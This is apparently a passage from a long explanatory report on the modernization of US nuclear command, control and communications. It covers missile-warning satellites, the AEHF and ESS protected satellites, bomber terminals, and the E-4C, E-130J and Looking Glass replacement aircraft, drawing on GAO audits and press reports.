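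GAO criticized the Space Force for awarding the Epoch 2 contract in May 2025, two years before the first Epoch 1 launch, because the designers will start without any results from orbit. The program office replied that feedback from Epoch 1 had directly shaped the design of later purchases. It said it had also learned from the agency that buys the low-orbit satellites, and so planned a longer 42-month schedule and earlier payments for parts with long delivery times. It added that the laser terminals met their specifications. Epoch 1 does not have to exchange data directly with the low-orbit satellites, which use a different standard, so the two networks will probably have to combine much of their information on the ground.

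### The low-orbit satellites

The Space Development Agency, part of the Space Force, buys low-orbit satellites in batches called tranches. Its "tracking layer" carries infrared sensors, and its "transport layer" relays data. L3Harris, Lockheed Martin, Northrop Grumman, Rocket Lab and Sierra Space share the tracking work across three tranches.

GAO reported that the first tracking launch had slipped by 13 months, to May 2026 at the earliest, mainly because laser terminals and sensors arrived late. It appears to have slipped further. The Space Development Agency had 63 Tranche 1 satellites in orbit by mid-July 2026, apparently all for data transport. GAO put 42 transport satellites on the first two launches, and a third load of 21 would bring the total to 63. The Vanguard USA's *SDA Tranche 1 launch targets Oct. 10 as GPS moves off OCX* (2026) also describes the flight planned for October as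 the fourth data-transport mission.

The agency still plans to launch Tranche 2 from the spring of 2027 and Tranche 3 from the spring of 2029. It has raised the number of Tranche 3 tracking satellites from 54 to 72 in response to demand from military users. GAO objected that the agency had ordered them in December 2025, 13 months before the first planned demonstration of Tranche 1. The agency also had not yet shown that laser terminals from two different makers could communicate in space, although the network depends on such links.

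In its reply, the agency defended a commercial approach that puts speed and low cost first. It said that more than one satellite would be able to see any place on Earth at any time, providing the stereo view needed to locate a missile. Ordering early avoids years of waiting between batches, but if Tranche 1 has a serious design fault, many satellites with the same fault may already be under construction.

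Large numbers of satellites also need many launches. Space Systems Command bought two launches for 18 Tranche 2 tracking satellites built by L3Harris. More recently, three military launches attracted no bids after SpaceX declined to offer its services, and two of them apparently involved this constellation, according to Asianet Newsable's *RKLB Stock Edges Up Overnight As SpaceX Passes On 3 Military Missions*, citing Politico. The Space Force's acting head of launch purchasing told Politico he was not worried that any mission would be unable to fly.

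### Turning measurements into warnings

Satellites send their infrared measurements to ground stations, where software removes the steady background of warm land and sunlit cloud. It then looks for bright points that move like a missile, combines points from successive observations and different satellites into a track, and compares the track with stored profiles of known missiles. From this it estimates the launch point, heading and likely impact area. Warning crews then judge whether the detection is real. A more sensitive setting catches dimmer missiles but produces more false alarms.

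The new ground system is called Future Operationally Resilient Ground Evolution (FORGE). Firefly Aerospace, whose subsidiary SciTec developed part of FORGE, says the system now processes data from a wide-view infrared satellite launched in 2022 (Defense Daily, *Firefly Aerospace Says Space Systems Command Using FORGE for WFOV Satellite*). The company's claim covers only one satellite and does not show that FORGE is ready to run the whole fleet. GAO's 2026 assessment has no separate entry for FORGE, but GAO notes that the medium-orbit program has to combine the work of six contractors, some of whom still use older software methods.

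### Golden Dome

Golden Dome is President Donald Trump's plan to defend the United States against missiles, partly with interceptors in space. It needs many of the same sensors as nuclear warning. A warning crew needs to know only that missiles are coming and roughly where they are going, but an interceptor needs a precise, constantly updated track for much of the flight. Satellites in low orbits are better suited to this because they can follow dim objects after their engines stop.

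The Space Development Agency told GAO that its tracking layer would serve warning, tracking and missile defense together, and that Tranche 3 would speed up the missile defense part. Space Systems Command plans to launch eight demonstration satellites specifically to supply data for aiming interceptors. In November 2026 SpaceX launched a secret military mission. The Russian broadcaster TVC, relying on unnamed specialist sources in *SpaceX вывела на орбиту спутники для системы ПРО "Золотой купол"*, linked the mission to a new data network between tracking satellites and interceptors.

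Sharing satellites with Golden Dome spares the Pentagon from buying two fleets, but it ties missile warning to a more disputed project. Trump has sought $350 billion for defense through reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass budget measures by a simple majority. Senator Deb Fischer, who chairs an Armed Services panel, warned Golden Dome's supporters not to count on that route, according to a news brief published with Defense Daily's *NROL-97 Mission Features First Agency Use of Falcon Heavy Rocket*. If Congress cut money for the shared tracking satellites because it doubted the interceptors, it would also weaken the network that the Space Force offers as a substitute for the polar satellites.

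## What is replacing the protected communications satellites and their terminals?

The best-protected US nuclear messages travel through six Advanced Extremely High Frequency (AEHF) satellites. The Space Force plans to move these messages to a new series, Evolved Strategic SATCOM (ESS), and Boeing expects to deliver the first two satellites by 2031. The terminals that connect commanders and crews to the satellites have had problems for longer. Command posts had nearly all of their new terminals by early 2024, but the Air Force doesn't expect a usable group of B-52 bombers to have theirs before late 2033.

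### How a protected link works

An ordinary communications satellite retransmits whatever reaches it, so an enemy can jam it by sending a stronger signal from the ground. AEHF is difficult to jam because it uses high frequencies and narrow beams and changes frequency rapidly. It receives at about 44 gigahertz (GHz), in the extremely high frequency band, and transmits to Earth at about 20 GHz.

At 44 GHz a radio wave is only 6.8 millimeters long, and short waves form narrow beams. The width of a beam in degrees is roughly 70*λ*/*D*, where *λ* is the wavelength and *D* is the diameter of the antenna. A one-meter antenna makes a beam about half a degree wide, which covers a circle about 300 km across when it points straight down from geosynchronous orbit. At 300 MHz, a typical frequency for older military satellite radios, the antenna would have to be almost 150 meters wide to do the same. A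 jammer outside the circle has to overcome the antenna's poor reception in that direction. A terminal's narrow beam also makes it harder for an enemy to detect the transmission and find the sender.

The signal jumps rapidly among frequencies in a pattern set by a secret key. The terminal and the satellite share this key and keep the same time, so they change frequency together. An enemy without the key has to guess the next frequency or spread the jamming over the whole band. The advantage this gives the user, called processing gain, is roughly *W*/*R*, where *W* is the width of the band and *R* is the data rate. AEHF's uplink band is 2 GHz wide, so a voice link at 2,400 bits per second has a gain of about 830,000, while a link at 8.2 million bits per second has a gain of only about 240. Faster links are easier to jam, so under attack users would lose video long before they lost short text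 messages.

A nuclear explosion at high altitude fills part of the upper atmosphere with free electrons, which absorb radio waves. The absorption, measured in decibels, falls with roughly the square of the frequency, so it is more than 20,000 times weaker at 44 GHz than at 300 MHz. The disturbed air also bends the signal along several paths, which makes it fade in and out. The transmitter therefore adds redundant bits and spreads the pieces of each message over time, so that the receiver can rebuild the parts lost to fading. Heavy rain, however, weakens signals at such high frequencies.

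Each satellite decodes the signals it receives and sends out fresh copies, so it does not rebroadcast a jammer's noise. Shielding and radiation-resistant circuits protect the electronics from the X-rays and gamma rays of a nuclear explosion in space. The satellites also pass messages to one another at about 60 GHz, a frequency that oxygen in the atmosphere absorbs so strongly that a jammer on the ground can hardly disrupt these links. The links allow an order to go from Nebraska to a bomber over the western Pacific without using a foreign ground station. None of these measures would stop a weapon aimed at the satellite.

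### From Milstar to AEHF

AEHF's predecessor, Milstar, was a Reagan-era project, but its first satellite did not launch until 1994. The first two Milstars gave each user between 75 and 2,400 bits per second, enough for text orders or a rough voice call. Later ones reached about 1.5 million bits per second. A rocket fault left one of the six in a useless orbit in 1999. Forecast International's *$2.8B Space Force Deal Kicks Off $12B ESS Program with Boeing* (2025) puts the cost of the constellation at $31 billion and says the need for more bandwidth was already clear while the Air Force was taking delivery in the late 1990s.

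The first AEHF satellite launched in August 2010, and its main engine failed. Controllers spent about 14 months raising its orbit with small thrusters. Lockheed Martin built six satellites, the last of which launched in March 2020. AEHF offers each user up to about 8.2 million bits per second, five times Milstar's top rate. It also accepts Milstar's slower signals, so older terminals still work with it.

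### Evolved Strategic SATCOM

ESS will take over only AEHF's nuclear role. Conventional forces are to get separate satellites under a group of programs called Protected Tactical SATCOM, one of which will use a mainly commercial design, according to GAO. An enemy could then attack conventional communications without also damaging nuclear command. But an enemy may now hesitate to attack AEHF because the United States might interpret that as the start of a nuclear attack, and purely tactical satellites would not have that protection.

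The Air Force began ESS in August 2019 as a fast-track program meant to produce prototypes within five years. In 2020 it hired three contractors to design competing payloads (the communications equipment a satellite carries) and test them as virtual models. They completed a preliminary design review in December 2023. Defense Daily's *Space Systems Command Gives Nod to Boeing Over Northrop Grumman* reported in July 2025 that Boeing was the final choice.

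Boeing has a $2.8 billion contract for two satellites, with options for two more. The company expects to deliver the first two by 2031, and the Space Force plans to have an initial capability by 2032, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Space Force Awards $2.4B Contract for New Nuclear Command and Control Satellites*. (The $2.4 billion in the headline is a mistake; the article gives $2.8 billion.) The satellites will carry the president's voice conferences, among other things, according to a Boeing release in ASDNews' *Boeing Secures $2.8Bn Contract to Enhance US Strategic SATCOM Capabilities* (2025).

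Space Systems Command called the order a first step toward a larger and more varied constellation but gave no final number of satellites. Forecast International estimates that the whole program will cost $12 billion, so the Boeing contract would cover less than a quarter of it. The Department of Defense requested $1.3 billion for ESS in fiscal 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service.

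In 2024 the program office told GAO that it had moved the contract award forward by nine months, to December 2024. The award came in July 2025, seven months after that date but about two months before the original one.

GAO published its latest detailed findings on ESS in June 2024. The program had started with an approved strategy but without approved requirements, an independent cost estimate or formal assessments of its technical and schedule risks. It had all of these by January 2024, but four critical technologies were still immature, and only one was close to maturity. GAO warned that the program risked expensive redesign if tests exposed problems. Officials had also postponed most cybersecurity assessments until the production contract, although GAO has found that weaknesses are easier to fix when programs look for them early.

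The program office replied that the prototype work had greatly reduced risk, and that it had written extensive cybersecurity requirements and planned more assessments. It withheld much other information as sensitive, including the contractors' names. Its plan put the critical design review, the main check on a finished design, after the production award. The Pentagon allows this for some space programs because satellites cost too much to build only for testing. As a result, the first two ESS satellites will have to serve as both test models and working equipment.

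GAO's 2025 and 2026 assessments have no entry for ESS. The 2026 assessment leaves out some classified programs without naming them, and ESS may be among them. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the four technologies have matured since Boeing won the contract.

### The terminals

Using a protected satellite requires a matching terminal. The terminal has to store the current keys, keep exact time and follow the frequency-hopping pattern. On an aircraft, it also has to keep a very narrow beam on the satellite while the aircraft turns and shakes. A terminal for nuclear forces must also survive electromagnetic pulse.

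The Family of Advanced Beyond Line-of-Sight Terminals (FAB-T) is the Air Force's attempt to build such terminals for everyone at once. Boeing won the original contract in 2002. DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational testing office, listed the intended users as the entire chain of command, from the president to supporting forces. They were to exchange voice, data, images and video through several kinds of satellite. Boeing (2006) advertised a software-defined radio, which can switch between types of signal by changing its software. Its advertised data rates were above 300 million bits per second, more than 35 times what AEHF gives a single user.

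Boeing began with the B-2 bomber, delivering a prototype radio for it in September 2006. A later model exchanged text over a working Milstar satellite, and the first complete terminal then went to the B-2 program office for testing, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported. The design matured slowly, and costs grew. In 2012 the Pentagon's acquisition chief ordered the Air Force to pay a second company to develop the terminals for command posts, according to DOT&E.

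The Air Force chose Raytheon, now RTX, in September 2012. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, Boeing insisted it had solved its problems, while Raytheon claimed its terminal already met 80 percent of the requirements. In June 2014 Raytheon won the $298 million production contract, replacing Boeing after 12 years.

By then the Air Force had also cut the program back. A Raytheon vice president told Defense Daily that the service had dropped the Advanced Wideband Terminal, a second version for other aircraft, because the budget had no money to install it. Only the command post terminals went ahead. DOT&E's *Family of Advanced Beyond Line-of-Sight Terminals (FAB-T)* later noted that terminals for the B-2, the B-52 and the RC-135 reconnaissance aircraft were still required but had been neither funded nor ordered by the Air Force. The Air Force had postponed the bomber terminals even though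 the B-2 had been the first aircraft to receive a test model.

Raytheon's 2014 contract covered 23 airborne terminals and 61 ground stations for the E-4B and E-6B aircraft and for fixed and mobile command posts, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *FAB-T Cleared for Production*. Operators use the terminals to pass on orders, control the AEHF satellites, manage their encryption keys, and relay missile warnings.

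The Pentagon normally limits early production until a system has passed operational tests. DOT&E reported that the Pentagon raised the limit for FAB-T from 53 terminals to 84 in February 2019. The 2014 plan called for 84 terminals in total (23 plus 61), so the Air Force could then order all of them before the tests were over. In 2021, DOT&E reported that the tests were still under way and due to finish in fiscal 2022. It put the results in an edition that is not public.

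The Congressional Research Service reports that General Cotton of STRATCOM told Congress in February 2024 that the command post terminals were "nearing fully-fielded status." This means most of the equipment had arrived, but it doesn't show how well the equipment works.

### The bombers' second wait

The Air Force resumed work on bomber terminals in 2020, when it gave Raytheon $442.3 million to develop one for use with AEHF. A later $625 million contract, awarded without competition, covered production for the B-52 and the RC-135 but not the B-2. SpaceNews described the existing terminals on the B-52 and RC-135 as decades old and designed for Milstar.

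According to GAO's *B-52 Bomber* (2026), the Air Force put its AEHF upgrade for the B-52 on hold in 2023. Officials told GAO that the design was unacceptable and that the work would have affected aircraft availability. They decided to hold a competition instead and are reviewing the requirements. Work to reduce technical risk was due to start in June 2026 and production in the spring of 2031. The whole upgrade should cost $439 million for 76 aircraft, or about $5.8 million each.

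According to GAO, the first usable group of B-52s is due between October and December 2033 and the last aircraft between April and June 2037. If the Air Force meets those dates, the last B-52 will be ready 35 years after Boeing won the first FAB-T contract.

### Slower links that back up the satellites

The Air Force gives bomber bases the Global Aircrew Strategic Network Terminal, so crews on the ground don't depend on the terminals in their aircraft. The base terminal receives emergency action messages by protected satellite and low-frequency radio, and staff then alert the crews. Tanker and reconnaissance units use it too. Once in the air, aircraft need their own receivers.

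The Air Force is installing a receiver on the B-52 for very low and low frequencies, below 300 kilohertz. The longest of these waves follow the curve of the Earth between the ground and the upper atmosphere, so they reach an aircraft far beyond the horizon without a satellite. The equipment only receives, so a crew can get an order through it but cannot use it to reply. It costs $284 million. GAO calls the receiver a mature component that already flies on other aircraft. Installation began in October 2025, although the Navy was still developing the signal format the receiver will use.

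The missile fields' underground launch control centers have a similar combination, with AEHF-compatible terminals that the Air Force added alongside their low-frequency receivers under the Minuteman emergency communications upgrade. Buried cables connect the centers to the silos. If the centers or cables fail, a relay aircraft can send launch commands by radio. A launch center is easier to equip than a bomber because its antennas do not move and weight hardly matters.

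The main drawback of low-frequency radio is that it is slow. The table below shows how long each link would take to send a 140-character order and a one-megabyte photograph, assuming 8 bits per character. The length of the order is in line with Blair's description. The very low frequency rate is typical of a single channel. Real links would take longer because they add redundant bits and often repeat messages.

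| Link | Bits per second | Short order | Photograph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very low frequency radio | 50 | 22 seconds | 44 hours |
| Milstar, slowest rate | 75 | 15 seconds | 30 hours |
| Milstar, top rate on the first two satellites | 2,400 | 0.5 seconds | 56 minutes |
| AEHF, top rate | 8.2 million | Under 0.001 seconds | 1 second |

Any of these links can carry a launch order, but none can carry a voice conference, because even heavily compressed military speech typically needs about 2,400 bits per second. The president can therefore send a decision to a bomber by low-frequency radio but cannot use it to discuss that decision with commanders. The case for protected satellites rests mainly on the need for this discussion before the order and for the reports that come back afterward.

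### Do the dates fit together?

The satellite and terminal schedules match reasonably well for the command posts, although the terminals came late, but they do not match for the B-52. The first AEHF satellite had been in space for almost four years when Raytheon won the production contract for the command-post terminals, and for more than 13 when Cotton told Congress that nearly all of them were in place.

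| Equipment | First usable capability | Complete |
|---|---|---|
| Low-frequency receivers on B-52s | April–June 2027 | April–June 2030 |
| ESS satellites | By 2032 | Depends on further orders |
| AEHF terminals on B-52s | October–December 2033 | April–June 2037 |

AEHF satellites are designed to last 14 years. The first passed that age in 2024, and the sixth will reach it in March 2034, a few months after the first group of B-52s is due to have terminals. By the time the last B-52 has one, every AEHF satellite will be past its design life. Satellites often last longer than planned, but the bomber terminals will probably spend most of their service working with ESS. GAO's 2024 assessment does not address whether ESS will accept AEHF's signals. If ESS needs a new type of signal, the B-52 terminals will have to handle both types from the start, or the Air Force will have to modify them soon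 after installing them.

For about six and a half years, from 2027 to late 2033, the B-52 will have only one of its two new nuclear links in service, the low-frequency receiver. The aircraft will keep its older radios, so it won't be cut off. Bomber crews can also take off before the president makes a decision, and they turn back if no valid order reaches them. A failed link would therefore be more likely to prevent an attack the president had ordered than to cause one he had not.

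The terminals also have to be installed alongside other B-52 upgrades. Officials told GAO that the bomber's standard configuration before it receives new engines now includes both the AEHF terminal and the low-frequency receiver. But the decision to start producing the engine upgrade is due in early fiscal 2029, more than two years before production of the terminals. GAO recommended that the Air Force rank all its B-52 upgrades by priority, and the Air Force agreed.

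## What is replacing the airborne command posts and relay aircraft?

The E-4B and the E-6B together fly three nuclear command missions, and each mission now has its own replacement program. An Air Force contractor is converting used Boeing 747-8 airliners into E-4Cs for the president and the secretary of defense. The Navy is buying the E-130J Phoenix II, a modified C-130J-30 cargo plane, to relay orders to submarines. The production decision for that plane has slipped by about a year. The Air Force has not announced an aircraft for Looking Glass, the mission whose crew can launch land-based missiles from the air.

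### Three missions, two aircraft

| Mission | Aircraft now | Replacement | Contractor | Planned number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command center for national leaders | 4 E-4Bs | E-4C | Sierra Nevada | 6 to 8 |
| Relay to submarines (TACAMO) | 16 E-6Bs | E-130J | Northrop Grumman | 31, including 6 for development |
| STRATCOM's airborne command post (Looking Glass) | The same E-6Bs | Undecided | None yet | Undecided |

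The E-4B has room for a large staff and can direct conventional forces and disaster relief as well as nuclear forces. It is also the secretary of defense's main transport. It cannot launch missiles; the Air Force once fitted the launch equipment to an E-4B as a test but decided that using these aircraft for Looking Glass would cost too much, according to TWZ's *New E-4C Doomsday Plane Could Take On Airborne ICBM Launcher Role*.

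The Air Force flew Looking Glass on its own EC-135s until 1998, when the Navy's E-6B took over. The E-6B's crews therefore include Air Force personnel. Looking Glass crews can launch missiles, and they also relay orders to bombers.

The Airborne Launch Control System lets an aircraft launch the missiles by radio, as a backup to the underground launch centers. There are about 400 missiles but only 45 centers, so an enemy might try to disable the whole force by destroying only the centers. Because an aircraft could take over, the enemy would also have to destroy the silos or find the aircraft.

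The launch radio needs a clear line of sight, so a Looking Glass crew has to fly fairly close to the missile fields of the northern plains. For an aircraft at 9 km, the horizon is about 340 km away (approximately √(2*Rh*), where *R* is the Earth's radius and *h* is the aircraft's height). A TACAMO crew can work from far out over the ocean because its main radio signal follows the curve of the Earth.

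### How a trailing wire reaches a submarine

Seawater conducts electricity, so a radio wave that enters it drives electric currents and quickly loses energy. The wave's strength falls by about 63 percent over a distance called the skin depth:

*δ* = 1/√(*πfμσ*)

Here *f* is the frequency, *μ* is the magnetic permeability of water and *σ* is its conductivity, about 4 siemens per meter in the sea. At 20 kilohertz, in the very low frequency band, the skin depth is about 1.8 meters. At 300 megahertz it is less than 2 centimeters, so a submerged antenna cannot use ordinary satellite radio.

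Even at 20 kilohertz, only about one part in 76,000 of the signal's power remains at a depth of 10 meters. A receiver can still detect it because radio noise from lightning, the main interference at these frequencies, fades in the water at the same rate. The ratio of signal to noise therefore stays about the same as at the surface, down to a certain depth.

Transmitting is the difficult part because an antenna works well only if its length is a substantial fraction of the wavelength, ideally half, and a 20-kilohertz wave is 15 km long. The E-6B reels out a wire five miles (8 km) long, which is half a wavelength at about 18.6 kilohertz. Trevithick (2026), in *Navy’s New ‘Doomsday Plane’ Delayed As Watchdog Says Developmental Concerns Are Now Realities*, expects the E-130J to have the same antenna or a very similar one.

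The pilot flies in a tight, continuous circle so that much of the wire sinks toward the middle of the circle and hangs steeply. A drogue, a small cone that creates drag, steadies the end of the wire. If the aircraft flew straight, the wire would lie nearly flat, and the conducting sea below would cancel most of its signal. Waves from a steep wire travel thousands of kilometers, and some of their energy leaks into the water all along the way.

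The submarine can receive the signal through a floating wire or a towed buoy near the surface while its hull stays deeper. It cannot reply this way because it has no room for a large enough transmitting antenna. The Navy also broadcasts to submarines from very low frequency stations on land, but their locations are well known. TACAMO exists mainly in case an enemy destroys those stations.

### The E-4C

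The Air Force awarded the contract for the E-4C, formally the Survivable Airborne Operations Center, to Sierra Nevada Corporation on April 26, 2024. The contract is worth $13 billion and runs through July 2036, according to Rosenberg's *US Air Force awards Sierra Nevada Corporation contract to build Survivable Airborne Operations Center*. It covers trainers and test laboratories as well as aircraft. Sierra Nevada is privately held and had mostly modified smaller aircraft before. Its *Sierra Nevada Wins U.S. Air Force Nightwatch Replacement Contract* (2024) calls the award by far the company's largest program. Initial funding was only $59 million, and under the contract's incentive terms, the government pays at least part of any overrun.

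Sierra Nevada beat Boeing for the contract to replace the E-4B with the E-4C. Boeing built the E-4B and the 747s that will become E-4Cs, but it stopped producing 747s in 2022, so Sierra Nevada has to convert used ones. It bought five from Korean Air, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *E-4 National Airborne Operations Center*.

The five aircraft from Korean Air matched the original plan, to replace the four E-4Bs one for one and use an extra aircraft to reduce risk. The plan has since grown. FLYING's *U.S. Air Force May Expand E-4C Order* relayed a report that Army construction slides showed six to eight E-4Cs at Offutt Air Force Base. In January 2026 General Stephen Davis, the head of Air Force Global Strike Command, confirmed to TWZ that the service wants at least six and perhaps eight, which would leave it one to three short. Boeing built fewer than 50 of the passenger version,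 so suitable aircraft are scarce.

Flight tests began in September 2025, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Starting to Ramp Up Development of New NC3 Aircraft*. They provide little information about the finished command center, because the critical design review is not due to start until fiscal 2027 and is due to last through fiscal 2029. The modified aircraft will have shielding against nuclear and electromagnetic effects, in-flight refueling equipment, and a computer system built from parts that the Air Force can replace separately. L3Harris has a five-year subcontract to help integrate the communications, which should run until about the end of 2030 (L3Harris, 2025).

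The Air Force plans to spend more than $10 billion over five years developing the E-4C. That is close to the full $13 billion value of the Sierra Nevada contract, which also covers production, so the program may well end up costing more than $13 billion, particularly if the fleet grows.

The E-4B's airframes should last until about 2033, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. If the design review ends on time, in September 2029, Sierra Nevada would have roughly four years to finish, test and deliver enough aircraft to take over. The Air Force seems to be preparing for a longer overlap, as a new contract to support the E-4B's communications runs to June 2037, according to GovConWire. That date is weak evidence of when the E-4B will retire, since the government can stop ordering work sooner, but the contract gives the Air Force a way to keep the old aircraft working if the new ones are late.

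Outsiders have little independent evidence on the program's progress. Neither of GAO's last two annual assessments has a separate entry for the E-4C.

### The E-130J

The Navy approved development of the E-130J in December 2024 and awarded Northrop Grumman the contract that month. According to GAO, the contract covers three development aircraft, with options for up to three more for testing and up to six in the first production lot. The Navy pays the company's allowable costs plus a fee that depends on how well it controls them. Navy officials chose these terms because fitting the mission equipment into the aircraft is complicated and risky. GAO pointed out that such contracts move much of that risk to the government.

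The Navy plans 31 E-130Js, six for development and 25 for regular production, according to an April 2026 Pentagon acquisition report that TWZ's *Navy ‘Doomsday Plane’ Fleet To Almost Double In Size With New E-130Js* described in August. The average cost is $732.8 million per aircraft with development included, or about $22.7 billion in all. The 25 production aircraft cost $360.9 million each, or about $9 billion together, so some 60 percent of the money would go to development and other costs outside the production run. The program office did not let GAO publish the number of aircraft or their unit cost in July 2026, but GAO's software figures are consistent with the same total, since $689 million is 3.03 percent of $22.7 billion.

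Northrop Grumman received its first C-130J-30 for conversion in 2025. The Navy reviewed the preliminary design of the first test aircraft in the spring of 2026 and planned a review of the full system for July. Trevithick puts the critical design review at the end of 2027 and the decision to begin production in April 2029.

That last date is about a year later than planned. An independent technical assessment warned in September 2024 that the equipment would be hard to integrate and would probably have to be made lighter to fit the C-130J-30. In July 2026 GAO reported that the predicted problems had occurred and that contractors were redesigning existing mission equipment to reduce its weight. A fully loaded C-130J-30 weighs about half as much as an E-6B, yet the Navy wants it to communicate on nearly every military radio band, from very low frequency up to the frequencies used by the AEHF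 satellites. It also has to carry generators, cooling and shielding for that equipment.

GAO also criticized how the Navy is running the program. GAO favors starting with a "minimum viable product", the smallest set of functions that users need, and adding to it later. Program officials said they had no such plan. They had fixed detailed requirements before development began and could not deliver less. They also said they had been too optimistic the year before about their "digital thread", a shared store of design and maintenance data, and now expected to use it only for upkeep.

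In its formal reply, the program office wrote that the E-130J "remains on track", that the office was developing a minimum viable product, and that its approach allowed for trade-offs. These claims contradicted GAO's reading of the program's records, and GAO complained that the office had provided no documents to support any of them.

The officials' original explanation is more persuasive than the reply. A relay aircraft that worked on only some frequencies, or lacked protection from electromagnetic pulse, might be useless in the one situation it exists for. That is a reasonable argument for requiring so much of the first aircraft, but it doesn't explain why the office later claimed to be doing what its staff had said it couldn't.

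Officials also called the program "on track" in the April acquisition report. This could be consistent with a one-year delay if the official schedule leaves enough time between its target dates and its latest acceptable dates, but the published material does not show whether it does.

### Is a C-130 the right aircraft?

The Navy flew this mission on a C-130 variant, the EC-130Q, until the E-6 replaced it. Trevithick writes that returning to a propeller aircraft has drawbacks. A C-130J takes longer than a jet to reach its station. It also flies lower, which makes bad weather harder to avoid and shortens the range of line-of-sight radios.

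The C-130J's main advantage is that it can use short and rough runways. The E-6B needs large airfields, which an enemy could target in advance, but there are far more small airfields where a C-130J could wait. The C-130J is also still in production, and the US military already has crews, mechanics and spare parts for it around the world. A surprise attack would probably catch most of the fleet on the ground, where the C-130J looks safer. The E-6B can reach a distant station faster, but that matters less if the replacements can start from more places.

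Availability is a greater worry. In 2025 GAO noted that the Navy had selected the C-130J four years before development started, and warned that the aircraft might not be ready to fly as often as the mission requires. The Pentagon's April report also lists availability as a risk but gives the details only in a classified version. With a fleet nearly twice as large, the Navy could keep the same number of aircraft on alert with a larger share in maintenance. The Navy hasn't said whether that is why it wants 31 aircraft.

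### How much time is left before the E-6B retires?

According to the Congressional Research Service, the Navy is upgrading the E-6B to keep it in service until fiscal 2038, which runs from October 2037 through September 2038. The Navy has published no delivery schedule for the E-130J, and the date of its first usable capability is classified. Operational testing, in which Navy crews try out the aircraft under realistic conditions, will start no earlier than June 2033.

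Most production normally waits for test results, so the start of testing is only a rough guide to when the fleet will be ready. The table also gives estimates of when aircraft ordered after the tests would begin to arrive, assuming one year of testing and three years to build and convert each aircraft. The estimate for the schedule before the slip is based on the assumption that testing, like the production decision, would have come a year earlier.

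| | Before the slip | After the slip |
|---|---|---|
| Decision to begin production | About April 2028 | April 2029 |
| Start of operational testing | June 2032 (assumed) | June 2033 at the earliest |
| Time from then to the E-6B's planned end | 64–76 months | 52–64 months |
| First aircraft ordered after testing arrive | June 2036 | June 2037 |
| Time from then to the E-6B's planned end | 16–28 months | 4–16 months |

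The Navy still has more than four years if the margin is measured from the start of testing, but between four and 16 months if it is measured from the arrival of the main production run. Another delay like the last one could use up all of those months.

Some aircraft would arrive earlier. The first production lot is to have three to six, and the Navy might put some or all of the six development aircraft into service, though it has not said it will. That would give it at most 12 aircraft, compared with 16 E-6Bs today. The Navy could also order more lots before testing ends, as the Air Force did with its command post terminals, and pay to fix any faults found in testing.

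The Navy could also postpone the E-6B's retirement, but the aircraft is already hard to maintain, and using operational E-6Bs to train pilots adds wear. The Navy bought a retired British E-3D, another 707 derivative, to convert into a trainer, then abandoned the conversion. It now trains pilots on a contractor-owned Boeing 737, which spares the E-6Bs some flying. The Navy says it will retire E-6Bs only as E-130Js replace them, so a delay to the E-130J would initially mean more years of costly maintenance. It would cause a gap in coverage only if the E-6Bs could no longer fly enough to meet the mission's needs.

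### Looking Glass without the Navy

The E-130J will not take over the E-6B's Looking Glass mission. Industry officials confirmed that the Navy has no plan to add it, even in the long term, according to TWZ's *Navy Drops Air Force's Mission From Its Next 'Doomsday Plane'*. Breaking Defense attributed the split to the two services' diverging interests. The Navy's weight problem may be another reason. If the radios for one mission are too heavy for the C-130J-30, equipment and a command staff for a second would make the problem worse. Looking Glass also requires an aircraft near the missile fields, while the Navy's own mission ideally places it over the ocean.

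For a time it was unclear which service would take the Looking Glass mission. In Breaking Defense's *Air Force poised to retake ‘Looking Glass’ mission from Navy*, Lieutenant General Andrew Gebara said that the Pentagon "has not backed away from that mission at all" and that a council of senior officers would choose the service. By January 2026 the Air Force had been given the mission. Davis told TWZ that his command was writing the requirements and had not decided whether to use a separate aircraft or the E-4C.

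The Air Force announced the program, called Looking Glass-Next, to industry on December 9, 2025, and asked whether companies could supply a complete package of aircraft, mission equipment, training and ground support. It planned an open meeting for January and a classified one for June 3, according to SamSearch's *Air Force Hosts Classified Industry Day for Looking Glass-Next Acquisition Strategies*. Officials expected approval of an acquisition strategy between July and September 2026. They requested $65 million for fiscal 2027 and projected $409.5 million for the year after, which suggests they hope to begin serious development in fiscal 2028.

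Using the E-4C would save the Air Force from developing another hardened aircraft, and the service describes the basic requirements for the two aircraft in nearly the same words. But the E-4C is bigger and more expensive than the mission needs, and cost ruled out the E-4B. The present fleet of four E-4Bs keeps at least one aircraft on alert. At that ratio, eight E-4Cs could keep two on alert, one for each mission, with little capacity left for carrying the secretary of defense abroad. One aircraft could hardly do both jobs at once in a war, since the president would want to be far from the missile fields, which would be among the first targets.

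In section 154 of the fiscal 2026 defense authorization act, Congress restricted part of the Air Force secretary's travel money until the service reports on its strategy for keeping an airborne command post, and named the C-130J-30 as an option to study. A version used only for Looking Glass would not need the submarine mission's five-mile antenna, so the E-130J's weight problems are a concern but don't rule out the C-130J-30. TWZ also mentions business jets as a possibility and suggests that satellites might take over some of the work.

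The report seems to have been late. The U.S. Senate's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026), the version of the fiscal 2027 defense act that the Armed Services Committee approved in June, would bar the secretary's office from spending more than 60 percent of its travel money until the report arrives. The committee would have had little reason to include this limit if it already had the report. The limit is fairly routine, since the committee used travel money in the same bill to press other officials on unrelated matters.

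The Air Force also has to decide what launch equipment the new aircraft will carry. It plans to replace the Minuteman III with the Sentinel, a new missile that is years late. During the changeover both types will be in silos, so an airborne crew would presumably need to be able to launch either. The Air Force is planning Looking Glass-Next together with its wider work on command systems for the Sentinel, so delays in one could affect the other.

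This program also has until fiscal 2038, and perhaps less time, because the Navy intends to retire E-6Bs as its own replacements arrive. The E-130J will have taken at least eight and a half years to go from contract to the start of operational testing. If the Air Force signs a contract in fiscal 2028 and takes just as long, testing would begin between the spring of 2036 and the spring of 2037. In August 2026 Admiral Richard Correll, the head of STRATCOM, told reporters he had "full confidence" in the military's ability to keep the present aircraft flying until the new ones arrive, but he left questions about the two programs to the Navy and the Air Force.

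## Who is in charge of the whole system?

Nobody below the secretary of defense controls all of NC3. Since 2018 the commander of STRATCOM has operated the system and set its requirements, while an under secretary of defense has overseen the purchase of new equipment. The Air Force, Space Force and Navy run most of the replacement programs and control most of the money. GAO examined this arrangement in three audits between 2018 and 2021. Two of its recommendations about who does what in NC3 were still open in April 2026.

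### Why the parts are hard to join

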